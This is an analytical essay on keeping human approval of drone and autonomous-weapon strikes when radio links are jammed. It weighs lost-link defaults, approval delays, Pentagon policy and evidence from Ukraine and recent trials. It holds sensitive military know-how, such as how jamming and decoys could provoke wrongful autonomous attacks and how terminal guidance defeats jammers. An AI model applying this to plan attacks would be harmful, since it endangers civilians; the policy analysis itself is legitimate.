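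Carey accepts that human approval can work where nobody is jamming the link or where a fiber-optic cable carries the signals, but he objects to making it the main safeguard. He would instead have commanders set limits by place and time before the attack. DiNapoli identifies a related weakness in the phrase "human in the loop", which sets no minimum standard for the quality of the person's involvement, so someone who clicks "Yes" without looking still counts as in the loop.

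Even a quick look can catch a gross error. Most of the cadets resisted the AI's wrong advice when the picture contained the answer, although they had at most ten seconds for their first judgment. A supervisor who sees logs on the supposed launcher can refuse just as quickly. But the cadets only had to identify an aircraft, not judge who was near it or whether an attack would be proportionate, and their result doesn't suggest that people can make those judgments in ten seconds.

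Carey's claim that a poor check is worse than none also depends on what the check is compared with. Holbrook and colleagues' participants would have done better without the robot, but they still did better than the robot alone. There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant had been wrong. That happened about 28 percent of the time in the first experiment and 35 percent in the second. After hearing the robot's advice, participants were right in 54 and 41 percent of the disagreements. Their check was badly biased, but it still prevented some of the robot's errors. Real recognition software should be much more accurate than the robot's random advice, so a person would have fewer errors to catch and more chances to reject a correct report.

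Carey's stronger argument is that approval can give commanders false confidence. If they think a supervisor will catch mistakes, they may accept software that they would never trust alone. A weak check could then lead to more wrongful attacks than no check, because without any check the commanders would not have deployed the vehicles.

Sources also disagree about how often militaries approve strikes in seconds. Early reports said Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets from an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, a longer review might not have solved the main problem.

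The time a supervisor spends on a request also isn't a measure of what they already know. A supervisor who has watched one valley for an hour may need only five seconds to approve an attack there, while one supervising six vehicles may be seeing the valley for the first time.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Kahn and colleagues tested whether people respond to honest information about reliability. They described the adviser as extensively tested in some rounds and as still undergoing testing in others. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases with the first description and 4.6 percent with the second, while members of the public changed theirs about equally often with both. A request for approval could therefore include how the software has performed in similar terrain, though only some supervisors may use that information.

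A plain display makes people slightly less likely to defer to a machine. In Holbrook and colleagues' second experiment, people reversed their identification in 65 percent of disagreements with a machine that showed its opinion in a text box, compared with 68 or 69 percent for machines that talked and reacted to the participants' choices.

Training looks promising, but the comparison between cadets and the public doesn't prove it works. Before receiving any advice, the cadets were correct 77 percent of the time in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, and they took the survey three years later. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research center, recommends qualification standards for users, because people who misunderstand what a system can do contribute significantly to accidents.

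The vehicle could provide contrary evidence by sending its second most likely label and the frame that fits its first label worst. Support for this is indirect. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically and verify the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A frame that clearly shows logs on the truck would be easier to use than a paragraph about the classifier.

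A second view helps most when it comes from a different kind of sensor. Scharre describes how a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in 1983 with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, asked the operators of ground-based radars, who saw nothing, and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A second satellite of the same kind might have made the same error, and two CODE aircraft with the same camera and software could both misidentify a decoy as a launcher. DARPA developed the teamwork needed for a second view but did not publish how many mistakes it prevented.

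Limiting the rate of requests would give supervisors more time for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for time-critical defenses. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that the benefit of extra time levels off after about seven. One study it cites for this is a laboratory experiment on drivers of automated cars, but taking in a traffic scene is a poor model for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The group itself calls five seconds a bare minimum, and a required delay doesn't ensure that the supervisor looks at the picture.

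Measuring refusals would help show whether supervisors look at the picture, but the refusal rate alone is ambiguous. A supervisor who approves 99 requests out of 100 may be careless or may have excellent software. Trainers can distinguish the two by planting errors in an exercise. If they insert 50 false launchers and the supervisor refuses 45, the supervisor has caught 90 percent. Airports already test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to those of real bags. The false requests should look as convincing as the software's real mistakes, because a supervisor who can spot an obvious fake may still approve an attack on a timber truck that the software has mistaken for a launcher.

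## What should a vehicle do when no answer comes?

Even a careful supervisor can't help an aircraft that has lost contact. Engineers or commanders must therefore choose before takeoff what each of the six aircraft will do if it finds the launcher and nobody answers its request. This behavior is called the lost-link default.

The software first needs to tell a lost link from a slow supervisor. The supervisor's equipment can send a short authenticated message every few seconds and confirm each request it receives. As long as those messages arrive, the request is in the supervisor's queue and the aircraft can wait. If nothing arrives for, say, a minute, the default takes over. A much shorter limit would trigger the default whenever a ridge briefly blocked the signal, and a much longer one would delay the aircraft's attempts to regain contact.

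### Six defaults

| Default | Military cost | Risk to civilians and own forces | What the enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep searching and hold fire | The target may leave before the supervisor sees the request | No mistaken attack, but the launcher may fire on troops or towns | Safety for every target that nobody has approved |
| Wait near the target and hold fire | One fewer aircraft searching, and more time near air defenses | As above, and the wreck of an armed aircraft may fall on people | Safety for the target, and a chance to shoot down the aircraft |
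| Move to regain contact | The aircraft may lose sight of the target | The picture may be out of date when the answer comes | Time to hide or fire |
| Return or end the mission | The search stops | Lowest near the target, but troops lose the aircraft's protection | A sky without aircraft |
| Attack only a target approved earlier | New targets escape | People may have arrived, and the supervisor can't call off the attack | Safety for new targets only |
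| Attack under wider authority | Fewest missed targets, but some weapons hit decoys | Highest, because nobody checks the target | Little protection, but a chance to provoke a wrongful attack |

CODE's aircraft kept pursuing their objectives without communications, though DARPA did not say whether they also held fire. An aircraft that flies on to the next valley can no longer see the launcher and would have to go back and look again if approval arrived late.

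An aircraft that circles the launcher can act on an answer as soon as it arrives, but circling also makes the aircraft easier to notice and shoot at. The crew may keep the launcher under cover until the aircraft runs low on fuel, but they aren't firing it during that time, which is a partial success for the aircraft's side.

Climbing is often the quickest way to regain contact. The distance to the radio horizon grows with the square root of height, so an aircraft that climbs from 300 to 1,200 meters doubles that distance from about 70 to 140 kilometers. This helps when ridges or the curve of the Earth block the signal, but it helps less against jamming because more jammers can reach a higher aircraft. More air-defense radars can also detect it.

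Many consumer drones fly home when they lose contact with their operator. This is safe for armed aircraft, but an enemy who can send them home by jamming their radio links will do so whenever it is useful. An aircraft that approaches its own side's air defenses without answering the radio may also look like an attacker, so planners have to agree on a route and a time with the air defense crews. A cruise missile can't land, so ending its mission means crashing it somewhere that planners picked beforehand.

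Wider authority would catch launchers that every other default misses, but it leaves the doubtful cases to software. In the earlier example of a valley full of other trucks, the software produced more than five false alerts for every correct one. A supervisor might refuse to authorize an attack on most of the false alerts, but a vehicle acting without one would attack the wrong truck after each of them.

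Aircraft in a team can have different defaults. One could stay over the launcher while a second climbs to pass on the request and the other four keep searching. An aircraft's default can also change over time. It might wait a few minutes, then move to regain contact, and go home when its fuel runs low.

### Will the target still be there?

How much a hold-fire default costs depends on how long the target stays and how long the approval takes. Suppose the launcher stays in the open for T minutes on average after the aircraft sends its request, and the approval takes D minutes on average to arrive. D includes radio outages, the queue of other requests and the supervisor's review. Assume that both times are exponentially distributed, meaning that the chance of the wait ending in the next minute is always the same, and that neither affects the other. The chance that the approval arrives before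 the launcher leaves is then

T / (T + D)

At any moment, the launcher leaves at a rate of 1/T per minute and the approval arrives at a rate of 1/D per minute. The share of cases in which the approval comes first is therefore (1/D) / (1/D + 1/T), which simplifies to the formula T / (T + D).

| Average stay of the target | D = 1.25 minutes | D = 10 minutes | D = 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 71% | 23% | 9% |
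| 10 minutes | 89% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 86% | 67% |
| 30 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 1.25 minutes is the average wait calculated earlier for a supervisor with six vehicles and a working link. For a bridge or a radar on a concrete base, waiting half an hour for an answer makes almost no difference, and a person could have approved the target before takeoff. For launchers that stay ten minutes, the same delay means losing three targets out of four.

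The ten minutes is an assumption. Actual exposure time depends on the type of missile, the crew's training and how much the crew fears aircraft, and a crew can shorten it with practice. Approval is also only one obstacle to catching a launcher. In the 1991 war against Iraq, pilots hunting Scud launchers could see the ground from their own cockpits without a radio link, and they reported destroying dozens of launchers. The US Air Force's official survey of the war later found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed even one, as opposed to decoys and similar-looking trucks.

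Repeating messages helps if failures are brief. Suppose each message has a 70 percent chance of getting through, as in the first example of jamming, and the equipment on both sides tries again every minute. With T = 10 and the same queue as before, about 82 percent of approvals arrive in time. If each message were sent only once, 49 percent of exchanges would succeed even if the launcher never moved. The 82 percent figure assumes that each attempt is independent, but a jammer that stays on for ten minutes blocks every attempt made in that time.

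The formula overstates the supervisor's chance of success in two ways. First, it leaves out the time the weapon needs to reach the target after the approval arrives. If that takes one minute, the launcher has about a 10 percent chance of leaving in the meantime, and the 89 percent falls to 80. Second, it assumes the two times are independent, which is unlikely because a crew with a jammer can switch it on just before driving out. D is then longest when the launcher is in the open.

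In another way, the formula is too pessimistic, because a trained crew probably doesn't leave at random. If the crew always left exactly ten minutes after the request, an approval with an average delay of ten minutes would arrive in time 63 percent of the time instead of 50. With an average delay of 30 minutes, the figure would be 28 percent instead of 25. The assumption about when the crew leaves therefore matters much less than the approval delay.

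### When a yes is out of date

An approval applies to the scene the supervisor saw. Suppose a picture waits five minutes for the link, the supervisor decides in half a minute, and the answer takes another minute to get through. The aircraft would fire based on a scene six and a half minutes old. A bus at 50 kilometers per hour covers more than five kilometers in that time. If civilian vehicles pass the launcher at random, once every 20 minutes on average, there is a 28 percent chance that at least one has arrived since the aircraft took the picture.

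A two-minute approval window would not prevent this attack, because the window starts when the supervisor answers, and the answer is only a minute old. The vehicle therefore also needs a limit on the age of the picture. If that limit were two minutes, the chance that a civilian vehicle had arrived since the picture was taken would be about 10 percent.

Expiry is especially useful under jamming because it ends an approval without a radio message. A supervisor who learns that a bus is coming may be unable to reach the aircraft, but the approval will still lapse. Expiry also causes more targets to be lost. If an approval expires on its way to the aircraft, the aircraft has to request another, which gives the launcher more time to leave.

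An onboard check just before firing can catch some changes. The aircraft takes a new picture and compares it with the approved one. If the object looks different, or something new has appeared inside the expected damage area, the aircraft holds fire and sends another request. Designers can make this check cautious, because a false alarm only causes a delay.

A limit on movement guards against a different mistake, attacking the wrong vehicle. A launcher driving at 60 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in an area of about three square kilometers after one minute, and about 314 square kilometers after ten. If the aircraft has lost sight of it for that long, the next similar truck it finds may be another vehicle. With a 50-meter limit, the aircraft must send a new request if the launcher has moved farther than that from where the supervisor saw it.

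These checks miss whatever the sensor can't see. A family may have taken shelter in a building beside the launcher. If the software failed to recognize a person five pixels wide in the first picture, it will probably fail again in the second. The first truck may also have left and another parked in the same spot.

Other changes don't show up in a picture. The crew may have agreed to surrender, friendly troops may have captured the launcher, or a ceasefire may have begun. A person could learn of these things by phone or radio, but the aircraft can't unless a message reaches it. The only protection is to make the approval expire quickly.

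### Weapons that an operator can redirect or call off

Some older weapons let a person change the plan after launch. The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk, a cruise missile that entered service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. It can circle while it waits, and an operator can send it to a different target in flight. The Harop, an Israeli drone that destroys itself when it hits its target, sends video to an operator, who can break off an attack and make the drone circle again.

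A planner chooses a Tomahawk's target before launch, and the missile continues to that target if no message arrives. The link allows an operator to change that decision. A vehicle that defers to an operator needs its link to get approval to attack a pop-up target, because nobody has made that decision yet. Jamming this vehicle's link therefore protects every pop-up target it finds, whereas jamming a Tomahawk's link does little to protect its original target.

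An earlier Tomahawk, the anti-ship version that the Navy fielded in the early 1980s, had to find its target from old information by itself (Work 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The crew fired it toward an enemy ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. After half an hour, a ship moving at 55 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in about 2,400 square kilometers, and other ships might be there too. The Navy never used the missile in combat and later withdrew it.

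The closest precedent for the launcher hunt is LOCAAS (Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System), a small weapon the Pentagon developed after the 1991 war to find ballistic missile launchers whose crews hid, fired and drove off. According to Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, it could fly up to 70 miles (113 kilometers), search 62 square miles (160 square kilometers) and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in larger areas or on longer missions.

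Work writes that a data link could have solved this problem, but would have added cost and a new vulnerability. The leaders had a weapon that could have attacked without asking, and they preferred to go without it. Their choice is some evidence against giving vehicles wider authority by default, though it concerns one cheap weapon and the recognition software of its time. CODE's developers started from larger aircraft that already had radios, so a link added less expense, but it was still a vulnerability.

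### Robots that come back to report

Vehicles that can't rely on radio can physically carry their information back to the operator. *iHERO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for teams of unarmed robots that explore caves and buildings where radio works only at close range. The operator sets a time limit within which anything a robot has mapped must reach the operator, even if no robot has a radio connection to the operator at the time.

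When two robots meet, they exchange maps, agree on when and where to meet next, and decide whether one of them must visit the operator before then. They then separate and explore. A robot that visits the operator delivers its own data and whatever it has collected from the others.

Two conditions keep the information fresh. First, the next visit must happen by the time the oldest data from the last visit reaches the age limit. If the limit is ten minutes and a robot returns with data from three robots, recorded at 12:08, 12:05 and 12:03, the next robot must reach the operator by 12:13. Second, the oldest data that the next robot brings must be newer than 12:03. Otherwise, robots could keep arriving on time with new data from the same two robots but none from the third.

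The operator can change the limit during the mission. Tian and colleagues suggest raising it gradually as the robots move farther away, since each visit then takes more time away from exploring. The operator can also ask the team to explore certain areas first, or move to another place. If the move would make the limit impossible to keep, the software proposes stopping points on the way.

Armed vehicles could use the same idea to limit how long they go without contact. They would be required to check in at fixed times, whether or not they had found anything. The supervisor could then cancel old approvals, and a missed check-in would be a warning that something had gone wrong. An enemy jammer near the launcher would have little effect on a check-in far behind the front.

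The method is slow for attacks on launchers, however. The time limit covers only the trip to the operator, and the answer still has to travel back. If an aircraft flying at 800 kilometers per hour has to go 50 kilometers to regain contact, the round trip takes seven and a half minutes. Even with an instant decision, a launcher that stays ten minutes on average has only a 47 percent chance of still being there. A second aircraft would have to stay and watch it to confirm that the object at that spot was still the one in the picture.

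Tian and colleagues' robots also face no enemy. Regular meetings at agreed places could give an enemy a pattern to look for, and a lost robot might take other robots' data with it. Their method accepts delay to gain certainty, but delay matters much less in their setting because a map of a cave is still useful ten minutes later.

### What the Pentagon requires

The 2023 directive would normally require senior officials to approve a vehicle that starts selecting new targets when its link fails.

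The Department of Defense also requires weapons to finish an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), an annotated copy of the directive, points out that the limit on area was new and that the Pentagon therefore can't field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and place. A lost-link default that let aircraft attack anything, anywhere, until their fuel ran out would break this rule.

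The directive doesn't require strict holding either. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It says this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Scharre notes that the 2023 wording lets any one of the reviewing officials request a waiver, whereas the old wording suggested that they had to ask together. The Congressional Research Service reports that a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The law doesn't give Congress a veto.

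Congress has considered going further. A Senate committee's draft from June 2026 would require methods for an operator to intervene or stop a weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). To work under jamming, a stop mechanism has to be on board, such as a timer that ends the vehicle's authority to attack.

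### When jamming changes the rules

Strict holding gives the enemy a reason to jam. The launcher's crew can switch on a jammer, drive out, fire and leave. If jamming raises the average approval time from 1.25 minutes to 30, the chance that an approval arrives in time falls from 89 to 25 percent. A commander who has lost soldiers to that launcher will want a setting other than strict holding.

If the aircraft gain wider authority when the link fails, the crew loses this reward. Jamming would bring on an attack that no supervisor has to approve, so the crew might do better leaving the jammer off and hoping the supervisor is busy. This is a serious argument for the policy, because an enemy who expects wider authority might jam less, and the supervisor would keep control more often.

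But the argument works only if the people who jam are also the people in danger. An enemy unit 30 kilometers away may be jamming to protect itself from other drones. The aircraft's own side may also jam its link by accident. A ridge or a broken antenna has the same effect. None of these makes it more likely that the object in the valley is a launcher, yet each would allow the aircraft to attack it without asking.

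An enemy could also trigger the change on purpose. They could park a decoy beside a hospital, jam the link, and film the attack that follows. They would then control both what the aircraft saw and when the supervisor could no longer refuse. If the aircraft always held fire until it got an answer, the same trick would only waste a request.

The aircraft's own side would also have mixed motives, because a unit that gets more freedom whenever its link is down has less reason to repair a relay or buy a second one. A commander who finds the supervisor too slow could even switch off the transmitter. Records of when and why each link failed would help investigators notice this afterward, but they wouldn't undo an attack.

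In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that officials should pay less attention to what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. On this view, people are always in control because they design the weapon, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. A trained staff that plans a lawful attack would already have exercised the judgment that policy requires. Deveraux also warns against reserving launch authority for unnecessarily senior commanders.

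That reasoning supports authority that a commander grants for a particular place and time. It gives less support to authority that begins when a link fails, because the enemy can influence when that happens by jamming the link. Losing the link also doesn't make the software any better at attacking without a supervisor. If it is good enough to attack trucks in this valley on its own, the commander can allow that before takeoff, whether or not the link works.

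A defender of the switch can answer that asking a supervisor takes little time when the link works but can take too long when it doesn't. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and a supervisor's check may stop being feasible under jamming. It is therefore consistent to require approval when the supervisor can be reached and to accept more risk when the alternative is to let a launcher fire. The commander would still have to decide before takeoff that attacks without a supervisor are acceptable in that valley, even if the enemy chooses to start jamming when a decoy is in place and a bus is on the road.

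## How has human approval held up in Ukraine and in recent trials?

Russia and Ukraine jam each other's drones all along the front, so their war has tested how well human control of attacks holds up when an enemy is trying to break it. Most of the evidence concerns small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry an explosive charge. A pilot steers the drone by live video from its camera and usually flies it into the target.

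An FPV pilot needs a usable picture and a steady stream of steering commands for most of the flight, while the supervisor of the six aircraft in the launcher hunt needs one still picture and sends one short answer. Under the processing-gain formula, an approval sent at 200 bits per second can withstand a jammer 25,000 times stronger than video at 5 megabits per second can. Jamming that cuts off video to every FPV pilot in a valley might therefore let the supervisor's approval through. But FPV pilots mostly work within a few dozen kilometers of their drones and fly for minutes, whereas aircraft like CODE's would search for hours, much deeper in enemy territory.

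### What jamming does to drone links

The highest published loss figure comes from a Russian source. EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks* quotes the commander of a Russian anti-drone unit, who said that only 10 of every 100 Ukrainian drones reached their target. The commander had an interest in reporting high losses, and attributed them to hills as well as jamming. If the pilot launches from low ground with high ground ahead, the link fails unless another drone relays the signal from above.

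Researchers at RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. That figure includes drones that broke down, crashed or were hit by gunfire, so the share lost to jamming alone must be lower.

Two other figures often cited in this debate don't measure lost contact with a pilot. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) covers Shaheds, long-range attack drones that at the time mostly flew to coordinates programmed before launch. Ukrainian electronic warfare (jamming and similar interference) could throw them off course by disrupting satellite navigation, but they usually had no pilot. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI estimate for long-range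 drones that have to get past air defenses.

The evidence for 2026 is better on where drones could operate than on how many lost their links. In the August Lieber Institute essay that dismisses hurried approvals, Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, who described a zone about 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Other assessments put the zone at 15 to 20 kilometers and widening. Carey writes that jamming routinely cuts operators' links there.

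The depth of the zone, though, measures how far drones can find and attack targets, not how far jamming extends, and many of their pilots still see a picture. Jamming in Ukraine is heavy, but it varies by place, hour, frequency and type of drone.

For about three years, dense air defenses and electronic warfare kept both sides from systematically using aircraft or drones against supply lines up to 100 or 120 kilometers behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In January 2026, Russian pilots began hitting trucks up to 100 kilometers behind the line, mainly because their drones now carried terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine on February 1, and within weeks the block was hampering the long-range strikes.

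In the spring Ukraine attacked Russian jammers, which have to transmit to work and so help an enemy locate them. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) quotes an investigator who tracked a 300 percent increase in Ukrainian attacks on Russian air defense and electronic warfare systems, with nearly 80 systems targeted in March and April.

Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* describes Shaheds that carry a jammer at the rear to disrupt the small interceptor drones Ukraine sends after them. An interceptor's pilot may have a clear link for most of the chase and lose it just before the hit.

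### Choosing the target before the link fails

The end of an attack is the hardest part to control because the drone is close to the target's jammer and far from the pilot. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometers from a tank that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. When the drone is one kilometer from the tank, the jammer's signal reaches it about 80 times stronger than the pilot's. At 100 meters it is about 9,800 times stronger. The drone is also descending by then, so a ridge or a row of trees may block the pilot's signal.

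The common response is to have the pilot choose the target earlier and let the drone finish the attack alone. The pilot flies toward the target and marks an object in the video. Software on the drone stores the pattern of pixels there and looks for it in each new frame. It steers to keep the object centered, so the drone follows if the object moves. From this point the drone doesn't need a link to the pilot, so jamming the link can't protect the target.

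Carey writes that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of meters from impact, and argues from this that human approval of every attack is "effectively dead". But a pilot who marks a tank has approved an attack on that tank. US policy classes a weapon that homes in on an individual target chosen by an operator as semi-autonomous. With terminal guidance, the last human decision comes a few seconds earlier, and the pilot mainly loses the chance to call off the attack.

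Those seconds matter much less than the delays in the launcher hunt. A drone flying at 70 kilometers per hour covers 200 meters in about ten seconds. If civilian vehicles pass the target at random, once every 20 minutes on average, the chance that one arrives in that time is less than 1 percent. In the earlier example, where the aircraft acted on a picture six and a half minutes old, the chance was 28 percent.

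The pilot also has more information than CODE's supervisor would. By the time of lock-on, the pilot has usually watched the approach on live video and perhaps received pictures from a reconnaissance drone. CODE's aircraft would search alone for an hour, find something nobody had identified before, and send a still picture chosen by software. Their supervisor has to decide after the search and send the decision over the link at whatever moment the launcher appears. An FPV pilot decides while the link is still good, since the pilot needed it to fly the drone there.

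Terminal guidance therefore solves the problem of losing the link in the last few hundred meters, but it doesn't help an aircraft that loses its link 50 kilometers earlier. If an FPV drone with basic terminal guidance loses contact before lock-on, it has no target and usually crashes or misses. It can't find a target by itself, so nobody has to decide whether it may attack without approval.

That is changing as recognition software moves onto small drones. Lorenz Meier, the head of Auterion, which makes software for military drones, says drones with its technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. In several hundred of them, software helped identify the target. These figures come from InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an article by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Manson they could not comment.

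Meier says that, for now, a human commander always checks a target the AI has found before allowing the strike. The technology can already do the whole job without a person, according to Meier, but whether to use it that way is a political decision that the company will stay out of. Tousley, the DARPA official, similarly left the rules on approval in CODE to military commanders.

Even if Meier's numbers are right, 6,000 strikes is a small part of the war, less than 1 percent of the Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025 alone. Defense officials told Osborne that Ukrainian drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets that year (*Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*).

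The Ukrainian operations most like the launcher hunt take place far behind the front. In May 2026, Ukraine's Azov Corps published footage of Hornet drones looking for Russian supply vehicles on highways around Mariupol, up to 160 kilometers behind the front line. Like the launcher, a truck on a highway is a moving target that nobody can pick before takeoff. The Kyiv Independent describes the Hornet as able to engage targets "semi-autonomously" but doesn't explain what a person approves or what the drone does if it loses its link. Those two details would be better evidence about deferral than FPV strikes near the front.

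### Cables, relays and satellites

Both armies have also worked to keep the link alive, so that a person can stay in control until the end.

The surest method is a fiber-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. Russian forces have used cable drones for ambushes, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The drone waits on the ground beside a supply road, and its operator activates it when a possible target approaches. This is a kind of deferral, because the operator can wait for hours without losing the link to jamming. But the drone has to wait near the right road, so the method is no use for searching hilly country.

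A cable also limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. It can snag on a tree or break, and drones that cross paths could cut or tangle their cables.

The cable has also become expensive. A 50-kilometer spool cost about $2,500 by May 2026, up from about $300, while a basic radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Both sides import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers, but Russia depends on it more.

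Whether a cable is worth buying depends partly on the price of the spool. Suppose a radio drone costs $350, and a cable drone costs $350 plus the spool but always arrives. With a $300 spool, the cable drone costs $650 and is the cheaper way to reach a target if more than 46 percent of radio drones fail. With a $2,500 spool, it costs $2,850 and is cheaper only if more than 88 percent fail. RUSI estimates that 60 to 80 percent fail, so an army that cared only about cost would have bought cable at the old price of $300 but not at the new price of $2,500.

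The calculation is crude, because shorter spools cost less, cable drones sometimes fail too, and missing a target has consequences of its own. Still, it suggests that the choice between keeping a human link and adding more autonomy can depend on the price of glass fiber.

Relays extend a radio link without a cable. Russia uses larger "mothership" drones to carry small FPV drones closer to their targets. A drone high above a ridge can pass signals to another behind it. In a mesh network, every drone can relay messages for the others, so traffic can go around a jammed or missing drone. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces use such networks for long-range communication.

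All of these relays are aircraft that an enemy can shoot down. Ukrainian interceptors have destroyed thousands of Russian mid-sized reconnaissance drones, and the Sting, a common interceptor, costs about $2,300. A relay that has to stay high and keep transmitting is at least as easy to find as a reconnaissance drone. A mesh loses capacity with every hop, and if it is spread thinly over a long distance, losing one or two drones can split it.

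Satellite terminals avoid most of these weaknesses. A Starlink antenna points a narrow beam at the sky, so it picks up little from a jammer on the ground. Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink is relatively cheap, extremely fast and "almost impossible to jam".

The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made partly of plywood and foam, normally has a range of about 30 kilometers. With Starlink terminals, Russian pilots controlled drones of this type on attacks up to 100 kilometers behind the front. The pilots could see a moving truck and steer toward it, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates can't do.

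Starlink's main weakness is that SpaceX can switch it off. SpaceX's decision of February 1 cut Russian forces off from a link that Ukrainian jamming had struggled to break. They began looking for substitutes, but Lee said that Russia had nothing equivalent. If an army relied on one satellite network for every approval, losing access would stop all its pop-up attacks at once.

Working communication links did not protect civilians in this campaign. On January 30, the Russian drone unit Rubikon published footage that reportedly shows its operators attacking cars, trucks and a bus along a highway in eastern Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War describes a "human safari" tactic of attacking any moving vehicle to make roads too dangerous to use. Per-target approval lets an operator spare a bus, but it doesn't protect the bus from an operator who has decided to hit it.

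### Swarmer's 100,000 missions

Swarmer, a company whose software lets several drones work together, has described operations in Ukraine that come closest to supervision of an armed group in combat. In February 2026 it said its technology had completed more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024.

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe operations in which drones send their pictures to a command center and communicate with one another. Software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue the mission, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. The operator looks at what the drones have collected, confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. Fink and Westlake say that they develop these systems, and they urge NATO to adopt this kind of software.

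If Swarmer's figure is accurate, units used the software about 150 times a day between April 2024 and February 2026. Soldiers probably wouldn't have kept using it if it didn't help them. The company also says that many of the missions faced persistent electronic warfare and had no satellite navigation, so drones with this kind of software can probably fly and coordinate in heavy jamming.

The number is much weaker evidence about approval. A mission may be a reconnaissance flight or an attack, and Swarmer does not say how many were attacks, how many drones took part in each, or how often the link to the operator failed. It also does not report how many targets operators refused or how many strikes hit the wrong target. Fink and Westlake repeated "more than 100,000" at the end of September. At the earlier rate, the total would have reached about 130,000 by then, so either use had slowed or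 the figure was out of date.

The groups have also been small. Press accounts of Swarmer's work describe a typical mission with three drones, one for reconnaissance and two that drop small bombs, and a crew of three: an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets the search zone and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. The software then works out when each bomber acts. A person still decides on each attack, but from video rather than a small still image sent over a low-bandwidth link. A crew of three for three drones also doesn't provide the staff savings that made deferral attractive.

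Fink and Westlake write that the drones can navigate, exchange information and divide tasks even when jamming disrupts communications. They don't say what a drone does if it has found a target and can't reach the operator. They warn that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence, and they want planners to check it before takeoff. The advice is sensible, but it implies that operators can't count on being able to step in later.

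### Trials with one operator and several weapons

Companies and the Pentagon have tested similar systems away from the war, where observers can see more of what the operator does.

| Trial | Human decision | Time of the decision | Jamming reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, January 2026 | One operator designated three dummy tanks | Before the drones attacked | None |
| Oklahoma, reported in June 2026 | No attack to approve, but the drones received new flight instructions | Before launch and during flight | None |
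| Segovia, Spain, reported in June 2026 | An operator ordered the final maneuver | During flight | None, though the test included radio checks |
| Pentagon trial, June 2026 | Commanders refused civilian trucks that drones had proposed | After the drones proposed them | None |
| Maryland, reported in August 2026 | One operator marked five points on a tank | About 200 meters before impact | None |

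Manson watched Auterion demonstrate its software on a farm in Maryland. Five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. A British tank from the Cold War stood at the other end of a cornfield. The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera, marked five different points on the tank, then flipped up a red plastic cover and pressed one button.

The drones flew the last 200 meters by themselves and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk charges instead of explosives.

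One person controlled five weapons here but made only one decision about a target, because all five points were on the same tank, which the operator could see on a live picture. If the drones had found five vehicles in different places, the operator would have needed to judge each one, and the single button would have saved little time. The red cover is useful because it separates marking a target from attacking it. In the Patriot accident described earlier, an officer gave an order meant only to prepare the launchers, and it set off an engagement.

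The demonstration was an easy test of the link because the operator, the drones and the tank were all in the same field, and even a modest radio could carry live video that far. It does support terminal guidance as a way to finish an attack without further commands, the capability that matters most when a jammer is near the target.

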